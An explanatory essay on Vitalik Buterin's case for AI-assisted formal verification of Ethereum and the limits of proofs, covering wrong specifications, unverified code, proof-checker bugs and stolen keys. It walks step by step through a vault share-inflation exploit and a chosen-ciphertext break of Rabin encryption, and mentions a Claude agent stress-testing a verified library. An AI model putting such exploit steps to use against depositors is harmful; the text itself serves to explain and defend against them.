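Buterin doesn't expect people to prove all software correct. He thinks AI will, by default, produce a lot of hasty code with more bugs than before, and that this will often be acceptable because a program with minor bugs is better than no program. He expects software to divide into a secure core and an insecure edge. The edge runs in isolation, with only the permissions it needs. The core controls everything else, so it must not have exploitable bugs. Developers would keep the core small, or shrink it, and use AI's extra productivity to make it safer.

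Buterin names four such cores: at least part of an operating system's kernel, Ethereum, the hardware for computations where speed isn't critical, and systems related to the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections). The division reduces the amount of code to prove and the damage a bug can do. For example, if a photo editor can open only the picture the user selects, a bug in it can't empty the user's wallet.

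The model is harder to apply to smart contracts. Ethereum prevents one contract from overwriting another's records, but a lending contract holds its depositors' money directly, so a bug in it can make the money disappear while Ethereum works perfectly. The contract is therefore at the edge of the network but part of the core for its depositors.

Contracts also depend on each other. The lending contract may accept tokens that another contract issues and use prices that a third one supplies. If either fails, the lender can lose money even if its own code is correct, so its users need guarantees about all three contracts and how they interact. Buterin considers checking such interactions a strength of formal verification, because the worst bugs often sit between two subsystems that people have examined separately, and a computer can check a proof that covers both. That is a good reason to write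 larger proofs, but it means the code that needs proof may not be very small.

According to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026), Buterin's plans for Ethereum include quantum-safe cryptography and recursive STARKs, which can prove the validity of other STARKs. A series of upgrades called Lean Ethereum (not to be confused with the Lean proof assistant) would replace almost every major piece of the protocol.

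The main property of a STARK is easy to state, but Buterin says it is hard to formalize all the properties people want from consensus, the process by which nodes agree on the ledger even when some of them misbehave. He still thinks it is worth trying, because consensus bugs have been so common.

### 5. Defenders can survive the transition

Even if provable code eventually favors defenders, thieves can steal a lot of money before then. The clearest problem is deployed contracts that can't be changed. Someone can still prove things about an old contract, and the proof stays valid as long as Ethereum's rules for running the code don't change. But if the attempt reveals a bug, the developers can't fix it. They can only tell users to withdraw their money, if the contract allows it, and thieves who see a public warning will also know where to look.

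Many teams may never formally verify any of their code. The Ethereum Foundation acknowledges in its *trillion dollar security* project that no single entity can secure Ethereum, because independent organizations around the world build its wallets, infrastructure and developer tools. Buterin answers that people are free to entrust their money to badly written software. That settles who is responsible, but it doesn't help users who can't tell good software from bad. Wallets could warn them about contracts without proofs, but someone would first have to decide which properties a contract must have.

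Proofs also need maintenance, since a change to the code can invalidate them. AI makes this much easier when developers only want a faster version of the same program, because the specification stays the same and the model can write a new proof on its own, but a new feature needs a new specification. In an emergency, developers may have to choose between releasing a repair without a proof and leaving the bug in place while the AI writes one.

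The formal-methods company Galois is more hopeful about the pace. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that patching keeps developers reacting to failures, whereas each verified system can produce better tools and make the next one easier to verify. Galois benefits if more people pay for verification, but it concedes that every verification effort exposes the limits of current tools.

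Attackers need only one success. If each of a thousand contracts independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%. A bug in one contract usually harms only its own users and those of contracts that depend on it, so the rest of Ethereum can survive many such losses. But a bug in the rules that every node follows could threaten everyone's money at once, which supports Buterin's decision to start with the core.

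By Buterin's own dates, the AI he fears will arrive before Ethereum has finished rebuilding its core, which is a problem for his argument. In his May 2026 essay, he worried about what a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos will be able to find two years later, in 2028. In July he said that Lean Ethereum would take three to four years, until 2029 or 2030. In an essay of 27 September, as The Block reports, he described Hegota, an upgrade planned for 2027, as probably the last "normal" one before automated formal verification and the other new technologies take over the roadmap. Developers can verify parts of the network earlier, but they also have to protect the old system while they build its replacement.

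Buterin addressed the transition more directly that month in an exchange about Bitcoin. Liron Shapira, an investor and commentator on AI risk, had given a 50% chance that Bitcoin's price would fall by at least half within two years because AI would undermine confidence in its security. Crowdfund Insider reports that Buterin took the opposite side, saying he was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and that the main problem was getting through the transition. He called the chance of an actual break in Bitcoin's hash functions or mining system "tiny", and expected Bitcoin to cope well with at least the problems that can be solved without social consensus, for example by updating its software.

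He added that about 90% of his wealth already depended on his being right, but this is weak evidence about security. Most of that wealth is in ether, which a co-founder of Ethereum might hold for many other reasons, and its price can rise or fall whatever happens to the code.

The exchange also leaves out the hardest cases for smart contracts, in which an unchangeable contract has lost or frozen money. Recovering that money may require the social consensus that Buterin set aside. Ethereum's community reached such a consensus after the theft from The DAO but not after the Parity bug.

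## What a proof does not cover: wrong specifications, unproved parts and stolen keys

Buterin concedes that a proof can't make a program "provably correct" or secure in the sense most people mean. To them, a correct program does what they understand its developer to have intended, and a secure one won't act against their interests. A proof compares code with a written specification, and nobody can write down the whole of a human intention. Buterin thinks nothing short of simulating a brain would close this gap. Attackers can look for mistakes in the specification and in whatever the proof omits or assumes.

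### A vault that can always pay

A vault is a smart contract that pools deposits and gives each depositor shares. OpenZeppelin, which publishes contract code for other developers, explains that a share's value depends on what the vault holds. If 100 tokens back 200 shares, each share is worth half a token. Vaults deal in whole units, so they round down the number of shares each deposit buys. The security firm Zealynx calls rounding down correct because it stops anyone from creating value out of nothing.

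An attacker can turn the rounding against the next depositor:

1. The attacker deposits 1 unit in an empty vault and receives 1 share.
2. The attacker sends the vault another 10,000 units as a gift, without receiving shares for them. The single share is now worth 10,001.
3. A victim deposits 15,000. That should buy 15,000 / 10,001 ≈ 1.5 shares, but the vault rounds down to 1.
4. The vault now holds 25,001 units and has issued two shares. The attacker redeems one for 12,500, having spent 10,001, and gains 2,499. The victim can recover only 12,501.

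With a gift of 15,000, the victim would have received no shares at all, and the attacker would have gained the entire deposit.

If the developers had proved that the vault can always pay every share its part, that theorem would have held throughout the attack, because there were two shares and the vault could pay half to each. The specification also needed to require that someone who deposits money and immediately withdraws it gets back about the same amount. An attempt to prove that would have failed at step 3.

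OpenZeppelin's *A Novel Defense Against ERC4626 Inflation Attacks* describes a repair. The contract calculates the exchange rate as if it had some extra shares and assets, which belong to nobody and absorb part of the gift. Here is the same attack with one extra unit of assets and different numbers of extra shares, if the attacker withdraws first:

| Extra shares | Victim's shares | Victim recovers | Attacker's result |
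|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vault) | 1 | 12,501 | gains 2,499 |
| 1 | 2 | 12,501 | loses 3,751 |
| 1,000 | 2,999 | 14,999 | loses 5,000 |

One extra share makes the attack unprofitable, but the victim loses as much as before. That version would meet a specification requiring only that the attack lose money, yet an attacker willing to pay could still hurt depositors. With 1,000 extra shares, the victim loses a single unit.

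### Whether financial goals are simple enough

Lending and exchange contracts only partly satisfy Buterin's condition that the goal be much simpler than the implementation. Some of their rules are simple, such as never lending out more than the contract holds. But a lender also needs sensible prices for collateral, and an exchange needs a pricing formula that traders can't exploit, both of which involve judgments about markets as well as code.

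OpenZeppelin's *ERC-4626 Tokens in DeFi Exchange Rate Manipulation Risks* shows how two contracts can go wrong together. A lender that accepts vault shares as collateral typically values each share by getting the number of tokens it represents from the vault and multiplying by the token's market price. If 100 tokens back 200 shares, giving the vault another 100 doubles the value of every share, and anyone using shares as collateral can borrow more. This can happen even if both contracts match their specifications. As CC (2026) puts it in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, "verifying ADD doesn't verify a flash loan attack". A flash loan lets someone borrow a huge sum and repay it within a single transaction, so an attacker doesn't need to be rich.

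Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most systems have no precise, coherent specification to discover. The exceptions, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, tend to have clear boundaries and stable, agreed goals. A lending market fits that description badly, because its prices come from outside and its managers keep adding new kinds of collateral. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the PDF format, but the resulting specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want other systems to do.

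That is too pessimistic about known kinds of attack. OpenZeppelin has published a description of the vault problem, so an AI model can suggest the missing property to the next developer, though this is harder for novel designs.

Writing a specification also finds bugs. Before attempting any proof, Nethermind wrote down what one financial protocol was supposed to do, and in doing so found a rounding error and a safety check that could lock out a legitimate user. But Nethermind also warns that proving 20 properties does not show whether a 21st holds. The exchange protocol Balancer lost about $128 million in November 2025, although parts of it had been through formal verification.

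### Bugs where the proof stops

CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, has had bugs of this kind. Buterin cites a 2011 paper describing a case where CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit because its developers assumed that the next program in the chain would catch numbers that were too large. A 2022 paper describes a version for a different processor that printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. Randomly generated test programs exposed this bug.

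A more recent dispute concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the same starting data produced different keys and signatures on different machines. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this to unverified code for processors that lack a particular instruction. It also reports five other bugs in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the software reused numbers that must be unique and could expose what users had encrypted. In another, the verified decryption code correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it crashed.

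Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts but said nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He also gave figures for HACL*, an older library he had worked on, which contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. If just over 1% of the code produced most of the bugs, the proofs were preventing bugs in the rest.

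Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports two wrong specifications and a false proof. One of the specifications concerns a step in ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The step should calculate 3,329 × *y* / 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. A programmer can do this by adding half the divisor to the numerator, dividing, and rounding down. The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, instead of half of 2ᵈ. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, it gave (0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

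The program itself used the right formula. A proof comparing the two would have failed, but the project's settings let the checker accept that part without a proof. The false proof stated that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit, and it went undetected because the default settings skipped slow checks.

These three errors undermine the project's documentation, which listed the affected parts as fully verified. They don't refute Bhargavan's claim about the running code, because none of them made the program give a wrong answer.

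Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen, which it sorts into bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (false statements that a proof assumes). Kobeissi has an interest in the dispute because his company sells security audits and has released a competitor to one of the libraries, but readers can check the arithmetic. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the projects differed in how they handled them, including whether they ran the proofs automatically and made clear what the proofs covered.

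The test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, is more encouraging. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, which is one reason to prove several properties. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent that could not see the theorems attacked the library. More than 105 million automated tests found no memory errors in the verified code.

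They did find two bugs elsewhere. The unverified part that opens ZIP files did not check the size a file declared, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of a tiny block of memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix.

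AI should make it cheaper to extend proofs to the unproved parts. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a full functional verification in 11.4 hours for $466.99, once people had supplied the main specifications and a library of trusted facts. But the proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors, which are the kind of code where Valsorda found the libcrux fault.

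For many systems, the whole chain from specification to deployed program is still too long to prove. Least Authority's auditors say in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that they can rarely connect the two within an engagement of a few weeks, and that they mostly use formal methods to find suspicious places for people to examine. Smart contracts have an advantage because anyone can compare the bytecode on the blockchain with the bytecode in the proof.

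### When the checker is wrong

The proof checker can also fail. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of one such failure. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

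Running a second checker would have helped, but it isn't a complete defense. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Some false proofs are easier to spot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. By Lean's logical definition, the extracted part was empty, but the compiled function returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same part was both empty and not empty, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. This trick works only if the proof relies on Lean's compiler. Lean can list that extra assumption, so people who receive a proof from an unreliable AI should always check for it.

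### Attackers outside the model

A security proof also needs a description of what the attacker can do. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method with a proof that anyone who could recover messages from it could also factor a large number, which experts consider hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that this same property lets an attacker break the method if they can persuade the key's owner to decrypt something.

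To encrypt a message, Rabin's method squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Suppose *n* is 77 and the attacker chooses 10. The square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and the attacker asks the owner to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave that remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker has found a secret factor of 77. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the attacker couldn't ask for decryptions.

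Physical devices leak information in ways that are even harder to describe. Someone who measures the electricity a chip uses over many encryptions may be able to work out its key. One common defense splits each secret bit *s* into two random-looking bits, *a* and *b*, that differ only when *s* is 1. A proof can establish that an attacker who reads only one of them learns nothing about *s*. But if the chip stores *a* and then overwrites it with *b*, it may use more power when the stored bit changes, which happens exactly when *s* is 1. A single power measurement can then reveal *s*.

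Researchers can add this kind of leak to their models only if they know about it. Bhargavan says Cryspen doesn't prove that its compiled code is free of such leaks, partly because compilers can undo careful programming. The leaks matter little for smart contracts, which have no secret keys, but the wallets that control them do have keys, so the risk there is much greater.

### Stolen keys and false messages

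Two thefts from bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, show that whether a proof can help depends on where an attack begins. Days before Buterin published his essay in May 2026, an attacker took $11.6 million from the Verus bridge because its code failed to check the amount on the source chain. The code violated a property that is easy to state: the bridge must never release more than somebody has deposited. Trying to prove this property would have exposed the problem, and about ten lines of code could have caught it.

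The theft from Kelp DAO's bridge in April was 25 times as large, at $292 million, according to a headline accompanying CryptoNewsLive's *Vitalik Buterin Just Published Something Every Ethereum User Needs to Understand* (2026). The attackers reportedly corrupted infrastructure outside the blockchain. If so, the bridge's contract may have worked as it should but received false information, and a proof about the contract would not have prevented the theft. The theft also locked out lenders at Aave, according to the same headline. Aave has committed to using formal verification to guide all its major development.

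Nethermind estimates that around 80% of losses in 2025 began off-chain, for example when thieves stole keys or tricked people. It gives no source, so readers can't check how it classified attacks with several causes or how much a few enormous thefts affected the figure. Nethermind sells verification and admits that it has a stake in the subject, but this estimate goes against its interests, which makes it somewhat more believable.

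Its financial argument deserves more suspicion. If flaws in code caused 15 to 20% of about $3.5 billion in losses, they cost roughly $500 million to $700 million, far more than the industry spends on verification. But only perfect proofs could save that much. Balancer had already paid for some verification before it lost $128 million, which would be about a fifth of those code losses if Nethermind counts it among them.

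Even perfect smart contracts would therefore prevent only a minority of losses, and thieves who could no longer exploit code would have more reason to steal keys. Developers can plan for this by writing specifications that assume somebody will steal a key. For example, a proof might show that no single key can withdraw more than 1% of the funds in a day. That limit wouldn't stop the theft, but it would give the owners time to notice before they lost everything.

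### If AI weakens the mathematics

The proofs may also depend on mathematical problems that turn out to be easier than expected. On 8 October 2026, Buterin said AI-assisted research might find weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, which developers are adopting to resist quantum computers (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). This cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM, the method in the libcrux example, is lattice-based. A perfect proof of the code would show that it carries out ML-KEM correctly, but not that ML-KEM is secure.

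The theorem about Signal is also useful only while the DDH problem stays hard. If a new method raised the advantage against DDH from almost zero to 50%, the theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee only that an eavesdropper's advantage is at most 50%.

Buterin proposes depending on fewer such problems. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* reports that he supports building on hash functions and leaving lattices as an option for later. That fits the proofs he favors, since the theorems about STARKs and SPHINCS already rest on hash functions. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports that he doesn't expect AI to break existing algorithms completely but thinks some may need longer keys, which would make them slower. He also advised people not to rush to move their funds to new wallets.

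### Saying the same thing in several ways

Buterin's main remedy for wrong specifications is redundancy. He suggests asking ten friends which properties a program should have and trying to prove them all. If a proof fails, either the program or one of the friends is wrong. If each friend had an independent 30% chance of thinking of the missing property in the vault example, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them would think of it. As with repeated bug scans, ten lists from the same AI model would help much less.

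Redundancy also catches errors only if someone compares the two versions. The libcrux developers had described the ML-KEM step twice, once in the program and once in the specification. The descriptions disagreed, but the checker skipped the proof that would have revealed the mismatch.

Ethereum already has another form of redundancy, because different teams have written separate versions of the software that nodes run. If one version has a bug, the others can produce a different result. CC warns that ZK-EVMs could remove this protection, since nodes would check a cryptographic proof from one program instead of running the transactions themselves. A proof that this program matches a readable version would replace only some of the lost protection.

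People also have to understand what a proof establishes. Buterin calls the final statement of his SPHINCS theorem barely readable, and in July 2026 he proposed a language that would make proved claims easier to read. It could show depositors that a vault's developers had proved it could pay every share, but depositors would still have to notice that nobody had proved they would get a fair number of shares.
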